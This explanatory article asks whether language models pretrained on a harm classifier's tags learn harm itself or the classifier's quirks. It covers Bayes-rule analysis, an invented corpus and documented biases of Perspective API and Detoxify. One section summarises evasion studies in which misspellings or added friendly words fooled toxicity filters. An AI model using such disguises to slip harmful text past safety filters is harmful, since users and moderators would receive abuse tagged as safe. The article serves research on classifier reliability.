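# Do language models trained on a classifier's tags learn the concept of harm or the classifier's quirks?

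## What does it mean to train a language model on a classifier's tags?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of building one, developers adjust the program's internal numbers on a vast body of text, mostly from the internet, until its predictions are good. Some of that text is abusive or dangerous, and a model that has learned to predict such text can also write it. One remedy is to run an automatic harm classifier over the text before training, tag each passage with the result, and later prompt the model for only the kind of text that was tagged "good". But classifiers make mistakes, and many of those mistakes follow a pattern. A model trained on the tags might learn what harm is, or it might learn the classifier's patterns of error.

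### Pretraining and the harm classifier

Pretraining works on tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. Given "The cat sat on the", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability next time. The procedure treats kind and vile sentences the same way. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* that a model that imitates the internet will also imitate its falsehoods and insults.

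A harm classifier, or scorer, is a model, usually much smaller than the language model, that scores how likely a text is to be harmful or toxic. It is trained on examples labelled by people or a larger model. For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify, a classifier for online comments that counts a comment as toxic if it is rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) graded web text from 0 (safe) to 5.

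To turn a classifier's score into a good-or-bad tag, the developer has to choose a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. Korbak and colleagues set a very strict toxicity threshold of 0.00056. Their "bad" tag therefore meant something closer to "not clearly fine", since a sentence could get it when the classifier gave it only a 0.1% probability of being toxic.

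The scorer also has to use little compute, because it must process the entire training text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built classifiers to filter weapons-related knowledge out of pretraining data. Its best classifier relied on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and needed too much compute to run over everything, so the company used a much smaller one. The smaller classifier did only slightly worse on a test set of synthetic examples, scoring 0.94 against 0.96 on F1, a standard accuracy measure with a maximum of 1.

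*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) lists removing, rewriting and tagging among the current approaches to passages that a classifier has flagged. Removal discards whatever else the passage could have taught, and Korbak and colleagues argue that it makes the model much less capable. Tagging keeps the passage and adds a label recording the classifier's judgment. *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* (Rallio, 2023) compares tagging to film ratings and to the "not suitable for work" labels on internet forums, which keep material available while letting people know what to expect.

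### One sentence through the process

Suppose a recipe contains the sentences "Melt the butter slowly. Kill the heat before it browns," and the threshold is 0.10. The classifier gives the first sentence a score of 0.01, but it gives the second 0.40 because many of its training examples were threats containing the word "kill". A script writes the good tag in front of the first sentence and the bad tag in front of the second. The tags are special tokens that the developer has added to the vocabulary.

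The language model trains on the tagged text as it would on any other text. It predicts "Kill" with the bad tag immediately before it, then "the", then "heat". Over millions of such sentences, its predictions after a good tag come to differ from its predictions after a bad one. After training, a user who wants inoffensive text gives the model the good tag to start from, and the model continues the way sentences with that tag tended to continue. In their toxicity experiments, Korbak and colleagues also set the probability of both tags to zero during generation, so that the model could not produce a bad tag partway through.

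In conditional training, a model learns to predict text given its tag, then generates text with the good tag in place. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a label has any effect. If the training data mix Wikipedia with the discussion site Reddit, an ordinary model has to infer from the preceding words which of the two it is continuing, and a few chatty sentences can tip it towards Reddit. A model that receives the source as an input doesn't have to guess. The good tag works the same way for harm, but it gives the model only the classifier's verdict, because that is all the tag records.

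Castillo and colleagues develop the technique further by replacing the pair of tags with a vocabulary of 844 features of the coming text. They feed these to the model through a separate channel that the text cannot alter.

### Before the text or within it

In the recipe, the tag comes before the sentence it describes, so the model uses the tag to predict the sentence. Maini and colleagues put the tag inside the text instead. When their scorer flagged a passage as unsafe, they inserted copies of a warning token at random positions, amounting to 5% of the passage's length. They never inserted the token in safe text. The model has already processed part of the passage when it reaches a warning token, so it learns to predict the token from the words before it.

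Maini and colleagues use this forecast to filter the model's output during generation. Their procedure extends several candidate continuations in parallel and computes, for each one, the probability that the next token would be the warning token. It discards the half where that probability is highest and picks the most likely text from the rest.

The tag's placement affects what a developer can inspect. With the tag in front, what the model has learned about "good" shows mainly in what it writes after that tag. With the tag inside, the model has become something of a harm classifier, and anyone with access to its probabilities can give it the sentence about the butter and check how probable it makes a warning. The difference isn't absolute, because the formula that Korbak and colleagues use also trains the model to predict the tag in front, but only from the earlier sentences, not the sentence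 it describes.

### Where the classifier and the concept part company

The *intended property*, or concept, is what the classifier's makers wanted it to detect, as careful human judges would apply it. A *quirk* is a consistent way the classifier departs from that property, such as raising the score whenever "kill" appears. Occasional random errors don't count as quirks because they give the language model no pattern to learn.

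The sentence about the butter is a *false alarm*, a harmless text that the classifier flags as bad. The opposite error is a *miss*, a harmful text that it passes as good. Suppose someone writes to a job applicant, "How lovely that they let people like you apply." A careful reader recognises the contempt, but the sentence contains no rude words, so a classifier that relies on them might score it at 0.02 and pass it as good.

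Misses and false alarms together make up the *disagreement set*, the texts where the classifier's tag doesn't match the concept of harm. Only these texts can show whether a model has learned the concept or the classifier's behavior, because a model that follows the concept and one that follows the classifier will tag all other texts the same way.

One real false alarm came from a Llama model that Maini and colleagues tried as a scorer before settling on others. It gave 4 out of 5 to a cheerful post about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and possible radiation exposure. The post had joked that the sun is a glowing ball sending out radiation. Such errors may not be rare among flagged texts. Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 regrade 975 documents that the classifier released with *Safety Pretraining* had placed in its most severe class. Claude rated 2.7% as severe and 61% as benign.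 The regrading was done by a model rather than people, and it covered only flagged documents, so it doesn't show how many harmful documents the classifier missed. It does suggest that the disagreement set can be large enough to matter.

Research on image recognition uses the related term *shortcut* for a surface cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the intended property. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved to other corners, because it had learned location and ignored shape. *SGD Provably Prioritizes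 a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), a mathematical study of how simple networks come to prefer the easier cue, describes how models that rely too much on shortcuts can be accurate on average and still do no better than chance where the cue is missing or reversed.

Every star in the pictures of stars and moons had the correct label, so shape and location explained the training data equally well. Tagged text is different because a harm classifier mislabels every text in the disagreement set, and the language model trains on those labels too. The sentence about the butter, for example, is in the training data with a wrong tag. The classifier's quirk explains the tags on such texts better than the concept of harm does.

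### Three things the question can mean

Whether a model has learned the concept or the quirks may be a question about the text it writes after the good tag, such as whether it avoids harmless phrases like "kill the heat" or produces courteous contempt. People can answer this by reading the output, if they judge it themselves instead of relying on the classifier.

The question may also concern what information about harm the model's internal activations carry while it processes a text, whether or not that information shows in the output. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations.

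The question may instead concern the link between the tag and the model's internal representations. A model trained on much of the internet has processed many examples of people taking offence at polite insults, so it may well represent contempt itself. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) gives a general reason to expect this: a system with strong predictive power needs compact summaries of the world and will tend to use the natural ones. But if the same model also represents "contains a word like *kill*", training could tie the tag to that feature instead. A probe would then find a serviceable concept of harm in the model, even though its output under the good tag followed the classifier's quirk.

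Training on a harm classifier's tags closely resembles an older problem in AI safety. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that predicts what a set of cameras will show. Somebody may have tampered with the cameras, and the model may in some sense "know" this even though the footage it predicts shows nothing wrong. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a later text on the same problem, contrasts two ways of connecting the model's knowledge to human terms. "Direct translation" conveys what the model itself represents, while the "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the same observations. In our case the harm classifier takes the place of the person, and training may tie the tag either to what the model represents as harmful or to its forecast of what the classifier would flag.

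### Why the scorer cannot settle the matter

Suppose a model has copied its classifier exactly, including its errors. After the good tag, it never tells a cook to "kill the heat", because the classifier wrongly flags that phrase, and it writes polite contempt whenever the context invites it, because the classifier misses it. A developer who grades the output with the same classifier will find nothing wrong. Korbak and colleagues used this method, *same-scorer evaluation*, to measure toxicity in their models' output.

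A model that had learned the concept of harm would score slightly worse when graded by the same classifier, because it would sometimes write harmless phrases, such as "kill the heat", that the classifier flags. A perfect score is therefore a reason to worry that the model has learned the classifier's quirks. Users of such a model would receive harmful text that the classifier misses, under a "good" label, and would see less of the harmless text that it flags.

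In *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, Dearnaley (2023) sets out the hopeful view that the model will learn the concept at least as accurately as the classifier applies it, and will improve on that through its own generalisation. The sceptical view is that the model will learn whatever predicts the tag, including the classifier's prejudices. Korbak and colleagues raise a similar concern about filtering training data, which they warn can amplify social biases, citing Albert Xu and others (2021).

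## What does the training objective ask the model to learn?

A training objective is a formula that scores a model's predictions, and training adjusts the model to improve the score. In conditional training, the formula includes the text and its tag but has no separate term for harm, so anything the model learns about harm has to come through the classifier's tag.

### Bayes' rule and the good tag

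The grade is called the loss. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit and a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of three. Putting a tag in front of the text gives the model one more input but doesn't change how the loss is calculated. *CTRL* (2019), an early language model trained on text with "control codes" in front, learned p(text | code), the probability of each text given its code.

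Castillo and colleagues prove what the lowest possible loss requires by splitting the average loss into two parts. One is the unpredictability that remains in the text once the context and signal are known, which no model can reduce. The other measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies in the training data, and it reaches zero only when the two match for every combination of context and signal. An ideal learner, with unlimited data and capacity, would therefore produce text after the good tag with the same frequencies as in the tagged corpus.

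Bayes' rule describes that text:

p(text | good) = P(good | text) × p(text) / P(good)

Here p(text) is how often a text occurs in the corpus, P(good | text) is the probability that the classifier passes it, and P(good) is the share of the corpus that passes. Since P(good) is the same for every text, p(text | good) is proportional to P(good | text) × p(text). *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) gives the same relation for generating text with any chosen property. P(good | text) describes the classifier and p(text) describes the corpus, so neither factor includes careful human judgement.

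Korbak and colleagues compare each sentence's score with a fixed threshold, so the same sentence always gets the same verdict and P(good | text) is either 1 or 0. An ideal learner would then write the passed texts in their original proportions and never write a flagged one. A developer could get the same output by letting an ordinary model write and discarding whatever the classifier flags. (Korbak and colleagues left 1% of sentences untagged, but they chose them at random, so the proportions don't change.)

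*GeDi* (2020) explains that Bayes' rule can also turn a model that predicts text from a tag into a classifier. The classifier multiplies the text's probability after each tag by the tag's frequency, then compares the results.

P(bad | text) / P(good | text) = [p(text | bad) / p(text | good)] × [P(bad) / P(good)]

This gets a verdict on any text from a model that wasn't trained to give verdicts, so we can check whose judgement the model has learned.

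### A tag inside the text

The warning token of Maini and colleagues appears only inside flagged passages, where their procedure inserts it before each word after the first with a probability of 5%. For a warning to come next, then, the passage must be a flagged one and the 5% draw must succeed:

P(warning next | text so far) = 0.05 × P(flagged | text so far)

An ideal learner's forecast approaches this value at every gap between words. A forecast of 5% corresponds to certainty that the classifier flagged the passage, and a forecast of 1% to a one-in-five chance. Castillo and colleagues derive a similar result for the part of their model that forecasts features of the next segment. Its loss is lowest when it predicts the rate at which each feature follows the given context. The flags come from software. Maini and colleagues ran two scorers and kept the higher score, so a high score from either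 one is enough to flag a passage.

The "text so far" includes any earlier warnings. A single warning proves that the passage was flagged, so the forecast is 5% for every later gap. Until a warning appears, each empty gap multiplies the odds that the passage was flagged by 0.95, because a flagged passage has a 95% chance of no warning at each gap. Suppose the words alone make it 99% likely that the classifier flagged the passage, or odds of 99 to 1. After 100 empty gaps, the odds are about 0.59 to 1, or 37%, and the forecast has dropped from 4.95% to about 1.8%.

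This matters during generation if the output contains no warnings, because an ideal learner's forecast would then fall as a long harmful answer went on. The search procedure that Maini and colleagues use largely avoids the problem because it compares candidates of the same length, which all get the same discount. A fixed cut-off on the forecast would still be affected.

### An invented corpus

A made-up corpus of 1,000,000 segments, each about a sentence long, illustrates how the Bayes formula applies to harmful text. The harm is either overt, such as threats and slurs, or veiled, such as the insult to the job applicant. Some of the harmless segments mention an identity, such as a religion or an ethnic group. Each percentage is a share of the segments of one kind, and the classifier always gives the same text the same verdict.

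| Kind of segment | Segments | Share flagged | Flagged | Passed as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt harm | 14,000 | 95% | 13,300 | 700 |
| Veiled harm | 6,000 | 20% | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| Harmless, mentions an identity | 49,000 | 10% | 4,900 | 44,100 |
| Other harmless text | 931,000 | 0.5% | 4,655 | 926,345 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2.4% | 24,055 | 975,945 |

An ideal learner that starts from the good tag draws on the segments in the last column. Of those 975,945 segments, 5,500 (0.56%) are harmful, compared with 2% of the whole corpus, so the tag cuts the harm rate by nearly three quarters. By the classifier's labels, the rate would be zero.

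The harm that remains after the good tag is mostly harm that this classifier cannot detect. Veiled harm makes up 87% of it (4,800 of 5,500), compared with 30% of all harm in the corpus. This share rises because overt harm has almost vanished, while veiled harm falls only from 0.60% of all segments in the corpus to 0.49% of segments after the good tag.

A model that had learned the concept of harm would draw on the 980,000 harmless segments instead. The classifier flags 9,555 of those, so the model's measured harm rate would be 0.98% even though its true rate is zero.

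In the invented example, 60% of the segments the classifier flags are harmful, but a real classifier may be right less often. Minder and colleagues used the *Safety Pretraining* classifier and counted any document scored 3 or more as harmful, which was 4.7% of documents. When they regraded a sample, 85% of the documents that had scored 3 got a lower score, which would have put them below the cut-off. Typical false alarms in the most severe class included domain-registration records, safety data sheets and source code.

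### The evidence in the disagreement set

The disagreement set of the invented corpus consists of 5,500 misses and 9,555 false alarms. That is 15,055 segments, or 1.5% of the corpus.

A bad tag could mean that the text is harmful (the concept hypothesis) or that it meets the classifier's rule (the classifier hypothesis). If both hypotheses allow for the same rate of random errors, say 1%, they predict the same tags outside the disagreement set, so only the 1.5% of texts in that set can help distinguish them. For each of those texts, the observed tag has a probability of 99% under the classifier hypothesis and 1% under the concept hypothesis.

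That evidence is strong, because each text in the disagreement set multiplies the odds by 99 in favour of the classifier. A learner that started with odds of a million to one in favour of the concept would favour the classifier after four such texts, and the corpus contains more than fifteen thousand.

This calculation assumes that the learner already has the classifier's rule among its hypotheses. A learner without it could only treat the wrong tags as noise. A model's potential gain from finding the rule can be measured in bits.

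### What the tag is worth

Castillo and colleagues also calculate how much worse a model does if it ignores the signal. The difference equals the mutual information between the signal and the text, given the context, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. When a classifier always gives the same text the same verdict, the text determines the tag, so the mutual information equals the uncertainty about the tag before the segment appears.

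In the invented corpus, that uncertainty is small. A bad tag is rare and carries 5.38 bits of information, while a good tag is expected and carries only 0.035 bits. The average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.164 bits per segment. This assumes that earlier sentences don't help predict the tag. In a thread already full of abuse they do, so the tag carries less information on average.

Now suppose the learner can tell whether each segment is truly harmful. The tag is bad for 72.5% of harmful segments and 0.98% of harmless ones, so the average uncertainty about the tag falls from 0.164 bits to 0.095. The concept of harm accounts for the 0.069-bit drop, and the remaining 0.095 bits depend on how the classifier departs from the concept. More than half of what the learner can learn from the tag is therefore about the classifier's errors, even though the classifier is right on 98.5% of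 segments. This share is large because harm is rare in the corpus, so the classifier produces 9,555 false alarms alongside only 14,500 correct flags.

Of the 0.095 bits, a learner gains 0.021 if it can also identify which of the four kinds a segment belongs to. This gain reflects the classifier's coarse quirks, which make it more likely to flag text that mentions identities and less likely to flag polite text. The other 0.074 bits depend on which particular texts within each kind the classifier flags, so a model would have to reproduce the classifier's behaviour in detail to gain them.

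### Why a real model may stop short

All these amounts are tiny compared with the information in the text. If a model needs an average of three bits per token, a 20-token sentence takes 60 bits, and the 0.095 bits that come from the classifier's errors are about 0.16% of that. A real model has limited parameters and training, so it may never learn something that reduces its loss so little. In that case, we could conclude little about it from an argument about an ideal learner.

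*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) supports this objection experimentally. The researchers mixed short biographies of invented people into web text and tested whether models could complete the facts. A 70-million-parameter model's accuracy stayed near zero until biographies made up more than about a quarter of the mix. At a share of 20%, accuracy was still near zero even after the researchers extended training until the model had processed each biography about 3,000 times. They compare a model of limited capacity to someone packing a knapsack, who takes the items with the most value for their space. Below a critical share, learning the biographies reduces the loss too little to justify the capacity it takes up.

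The threshold for learning biographies may also apply to simple rules. Biographies are arbitrary facts that a model must store one by one, whereas "mentions of a religion raise the score" is a single rule that applies to thousands of segments. But Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold when the rare material taught a general skill, calculating the slope of a line through two points.

How much a control signal improves a model's predictions also seems to affect how far the model relies on it. Castillo and colleagues increased this improvement by splicing together segments from different documents, so that the signal helped more with prediction and the preceding text helped less. In a comparison at 400 million parameters, splicing made their model 12.2% more steerable at the strongest setting. By the same reasoning, training on a single good-or-bad tag that carries a fraction of a bit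 should do little to make a model learn the classifier's behavior in detail.

The objection is weaker against coarse quirks than against fine ones. A model that predicts text well probably already represents religions, politeness and the word "kill", so linking one of these to the tag should take little extra capacity. The model would also have many examples to learn from. Korbak and colleagues trained on 3.32 billion tokens, or roughly 166 million sentences at 20 tokens each. If their classifier had erred as often as the invented classifier, about 2.5 million of those sentences would have carried a wrong tag.

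The protection also doesn't last as models grow. In the experiments by Gu and colleagues, the critical share fell as the model got larger. A larger model should come closer to the ideal learner, which copies the classifier. Before that point, the outcome depends on the learner's own bias, meaning which patterns it picks up first when several would lower the loss. Experiments with faulty labels are needed to identify that bias.

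### Testing a trained model

The overall rate of agreement with the classifier cannot show whether the model learned the concept or the quirks, because a model that had learned the concept perfectly would still agree with the invented classifier on 98.5% of segments. The test has to compare the verdicts of the classifier, the model and careful human judges on each text in the disagreement set. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) used a similar split. It trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, and measured how often the strong model agreed with its supervisor separately on examples where the supervisor was right and where it was wrong.

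If the tag comes before the text, a tester can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the model assigns to a bad tag given the text. If warnings appear inside the text, the tester can divide the model's predicted probability of a warning by 0.05 and correct for the gaps without warnings. The table shows the probability of a bad tag that three kinds of learner would assign to texts in the invented corpus. The first uses only whether a text is harmful, the second uses only which of the four kinds it belongs to, and the third copies the classifier.

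| Text | Knows only harm | Knows the four kinds | Copies the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless identity mention, flagged | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Harmless identity mention, passed | 1% | 10% | 0% |
| Veiled harm, flagged | 73% | 20% | 100% |
| Veiled harm, passed | 73% | 20% | 0% |

The probabilities matter more than yes-or-no verdicts, because a tester who recorded only the verdicts could miss a quirk. With a cut-off at 50%, the learner that distinguishes the four kinds would label every harmless identity mention good, as the human judges do. Yet it gives these texts a probability of a bad tag twenty times as high as it gives other harmless text.

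Collecting the texts takes a lot of reading, especially for misses. In the invented corpus, judges would have to read about 1,260 flagged segments to find 500 false alarms, and about 89,000 passed segments to find 500 misses. A second, better scorer could shorten the search, but the sample would then lack whatever both scorers miss. People could also write veiled insults and keep the ones that the classifier passes.

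A developer can avoid much of this work by planting a quirk. For example, the developer could alter the scorer to also flag every segment containing the word "marigold", train one model on the altered tags and another on the original tags, and count how often each model writes the word after the good tag. The planted part of the disagreement set would be exactly the harmless segments that contain "marigold" and that the original scorer passed. The developer could also vary how common the word is to look for a threshold like the one Gu and colleagues found.

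Some real quirks would also work. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that a classifier used to select high-quality text for pretraining favoured short texts, because its examples of high quality were shorter than the web text they were compared with. The researchers retrained the classifier on longer examples to reduce this bias. They were studying filtering, but a tagging experiment could use the same two versions of the classifier. If a model trained on the original version's tags wrote shorter text after the good tag than a model trained on the retrained version's tags, it would have learned the quirk.

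A planted word is easier to learn than most natural quirks, so a model that learns to stop using "marigold" might still not learn a classifier's subtler quirks. If a model failed to learn the word at a given frequency, that would be more informative, because the model would also be unlikely to learn a more complex quirk that was equally rare.

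## What do harm classifiers get wrong?

The classifier in the invented corpus had two regular faults. It flagged some harmless text that mentions an identity and missed most veiled harm. Real harm classifiers have both faults. The best-documented case is Perspective API, a free online service that gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, including 29 that used it to filter pretraining data.

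Jigsaw will close Perspective after 31 December 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective's faults still matter for tagging, because Detoxify, the scorer that Korbak and colleagues used, was trained on data that Jigsaw released.

### Words that name a group

The best-known fault is that classifiers rate harmless mentions of gay people as toxic. Jigsaw's own researchers described it in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017). They worked with 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles, each labelled by human raters as toxic or not. Early classifiers trained on these labels gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg,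 Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) isolates the problem with two sentences that differ by one word. Toxicity classifiers predict that "Some people are gay" is toxic but that "Some people are straight" is not.

The cause was the choice of comments in the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In the team's test sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had a similar share, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a comment containing the word was toxic:

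P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%

*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) counted the comments directly and found almost the same rate: 57.4% of the 868 comments containing "gay" were labelled toxic. If a classifier's only information about a comment were that it contained "gay", it would be right to multiply its estimate by six. This holds even if the raters made no mistakes, and *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) describes the labels on such comments as mostly correct in context. The classifier errs when it applies the statistic to a sentence whose other words make it plainly harmless, or to a kind of text in which people mostly use the word neutrally.

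To measure the fault, Dixon and colleagues made 77,000 short examples, half of them toxic, by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I am a ... person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ...". They compared the rate of false alarms for each term with the overall rate. They then retrained the classifier with 4,620 extra passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen so that the worst-affected terms also appeared in plenty of harmless text. The differences between terms shrank by 29%. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help.

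The usual test showed neither the fault nor the repair. On ordinary comments, the classifier's AUC, which measures how reliably it ranks toxic comments above harmless ones (1 is perfect), was 0.960 before the repair and 0.959 after. Jigsaw used the same technique in a later version of Perspective, and *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) found that the bias against words such as "gay" and "lesbian" had shrunk but not disappeared.

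The repair also requires somebody to list the terms in advance, and some cues would be hard to guess. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) found that a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments apparently treated the opening "redirect talk:" as a strong sign that a comment was harmless. Pages with that opening follow a fixed template, so the cue worked well on Wikipedia even though it has nothing to do with harm.

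### Dialect

African-American English is a dialect used by many Black Americans and some other people. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on two collections of labelled tweets and estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The classifier trained on the first collection wrongly labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African-American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The classifier trained on the second wrongly labelled 26.0% of the non-abusive tweets in African-American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in white-aligned English.

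Judged by accuracy, the first classifier appeared to do better on African-American English, labeling 94.3% of those tweets correctly and 87.5% of the others. But more than three quarters of the tweets in that collection were labeled "offensive", and the share was even higher among those in African-American English, so a classifier could score well by calling nearly everything in the dialect offensive. The people who assembled the collection had begun by searching for 1,000 terms from a hate speech database.

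The estimate of dialect is rough, but Sap and colleagues found a similar gap when they used tweets from people who had reported their own race. Their comparison assumes that the average tweet is equally toxic in both groups. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets, so the problem wasn't limited to one set of labels. Perspective had the same problem, scoring "I saw his ass yesterday", which is inoffensive in African-American English, at 95% and "I saw him yesterday" at 6%.

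Here the labels were part of the problem. Sap and colleagues asked paid raters whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. When raters saw only the text, 42.5% of their answers about tweets in African-American English were "yes". Telling them the dialect lowered this to 33.1%, and asking them to consider the author's likely race lowered it to 30.1%.

This makes the dialect error harder to repair than the one about "gay". Adding more harmless tweets to the training data would help little if raters labeled them offensive. A test that used the same raters' labels would also count the classifier's false alarms as correct.

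### Quoted insults and reclaimed slurs

People who condemn an insult often have to repeat it, and members of a group sometimes use a slur about themselves without hostility. Readers can usually recognise these uses from who is speaking to whom, but Perspective scores a text without that information. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which it labelled replies opposing hate speech as hateful and flagged reclaimed slurs too often.

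*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) describes a commenter who objected to other people's "'he did this because he is gay' bigotry". Perspective gave the comment a toxicity score of 0.77, and 80% of a comparison group of raters also called it toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did. Another commenter hoped, in elaborate pseudo-scientific language, that a parasite carried by cats would rid the planet of a certain group. Perspective gave that comment only 0.43, and nobody in the comparison group called it toxic, but all the LGBTQ raters did.

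These are a few selected comments, but they show a problem with the idea of a disagreement set. We defined the intended property by what careful human judges would decide, and the judges disagree about these comments. One group would consider Perspective's flag on the first comment a false alarm, while the other would consider it correct. Anyone who tests a tag-trained model on such texts has to specify whose judgement to use as the standard.

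### Tests built around the weak points

Test data usually come from the same source as the training data and share its gaps, so Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote a separate set of tests, *HateCheck*. They used earlier research and interviews with civil society groups to identify 29 things a hate speech detector should be able to do, then wrote test cases for each.

The tests include hateful sentences and harmless ones with similar vocabulary. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the method to ten more languages, has tests for hate expressed through slurs and profanity, and others in which someone quotes hate speech to oppose it. A classifier that relied only on the shared words would label both kinds of sentence the same way and get one of them wrong. Röttger and colleagues found critical weaknesses in both the research models they tested, which were then close to the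 best available, and two popular commercial products.

Such a suite is a quick way to build the disagreement set. Its texts already have clear human verdicts, so a tester only needs to run the scorer and keep the cases it gets wrong. Because the sentences are invented, however, they can show that a fault exists but not how often it occurs on the web.

### Harm in polite words

Misses are harder to study than false alarms because people tend to look for harmful text by searching for harmful words. A dataset built from a list of slurs will contain few insults like the one to the job applicant, so a classifier trained on it will have little chance to learn to recognize them.

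*ToxiGen* (2022) addressed the shortage by having a language model write the examples. The dataset contains over 274,000 sentences about 13 minority groups, and its harmful sentences are mostly implicit, without slurs or swearing. Each group appears in about as many harmless sentences as harmful ones, so the mention of a group doesn't predict the label. The researchers also used a toxicity classifier to steer the language model's choice of words toward sentences the classifier would misjudge. This worked against several publicly available detectors.

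In a check on a subset of *ToxiGen*, people took 90.5% of the machine-written sentences for human writing. Further training on *ToxiGen* also improved existing classifiers on three datasets written by people, so the misses come at least partly from gaps in the training data. But Hartmann and colleagues report, in an audit published in 2025, that Perspective, the most widely used tool, still systematically missed implicit hate speech, which readers need background knowledge to recognise.

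Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so it missed any abuse after that point. Its published documentation left out this limit. It was weaker outside English, too. In one study cited by Hartmann and colleagues, it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

### What evasion reveals

Within weeks of Perspective's launch, *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017) showed that small changes to abusive phrases could sharply lower their toxicity scores. The phrases came from examples on Perspective's website, and the changes were mostly misspellings that a reader would understand at once. *All You Need is "Love"* (2018) found that similar changes, and adding innocuous words such as "love", easily fooled a range of hate speech detectors.

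These changes leave the meaning intact, so when they lower the score, they reveal what the classifier was relying on. If a misspelling lowers the score, the classifier was relying on the word's exact spelling and had not recognised the insult in any other way. If adding a friendly word lowers it, the classifier was in effect averaging over the words in the text, since one kind word doesn't make a threat less threatening.

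Negating a comment tests the reverse case, because it changes the meaning but almost none of the words. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) studies negated toxic comments and treats them as a continuing weakness of Perspective. If the toxicity score stays high for "you are not stupid", that false alarm has the same cause as the misses above.

Evasion studies test worst cases, so they don't measure the error rate on ordinary text. They also can't show that a classifier relies only on individual words. Still, people online disguise insults to get past moderators, and a scorer vulnerable to these disguises would tag those posts as good.

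### Which faults have shrunk?

Perspective's record of improvement is mixed. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* reported that Perspective had improved greatly by 2020, three years after its launch, and the work on identity terms supports that. But Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, tested the service after a major update in 2022 and still found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxic language. *Not-in-Perspective* found no significant improvement since the 2017 evasion study. Jigsaw could fix faults tied to a known list of words more easily than faults caused by the classifier's general reliance on words.

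Results from 2025 are similar. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of hate speech detection in realistic conditions, in which Perspective performed very poorly but still better than models built by academic researchers. They also describe over-flagging of African-American English and LGBTQ content as continuing problems.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without letting users request a particular version. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, reducing the number labelled toxic by 49%. The same tag could therefore reflect different quirks in two training corpora tagged a year apart.

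Less is known about the systems that are replacing Perspective. OpenAI's moderation service uses 13 fixed categories, and the company can change the model behind it without changing its name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which developers can download, take a written definition of harm as part of their input. This lets a developer correct a definition that is too broad or too narrow, but the model may still apply it badly. Hartmann and colleagues warn against assuming that closed competitors are better than Perspective merely because fewer people have documented their faults. Jigsaw published far more about Perspective than those competitors have about their own systems.

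Maini and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 and a simple profanity checker on their own safety data, and both did very poorly. The labels may partly explain this, because they followed a rubric that gives one point for words like "damn" and two for a passing mention of controversial topics.

### Detoxify on web text

Detoxify was trained on data from Jigsaw's three public competitions on toxic comments. Its documentation warns that the model scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author" and may be biased against vulnerable minorities.

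It also inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, which was broader in practice than the published definition. That definition requires a comment to be both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, but Jigsaw's instructions let raters apply the label if either condition held. A rude comment that was unlikely to drive anyone away could therefore count as toxic.

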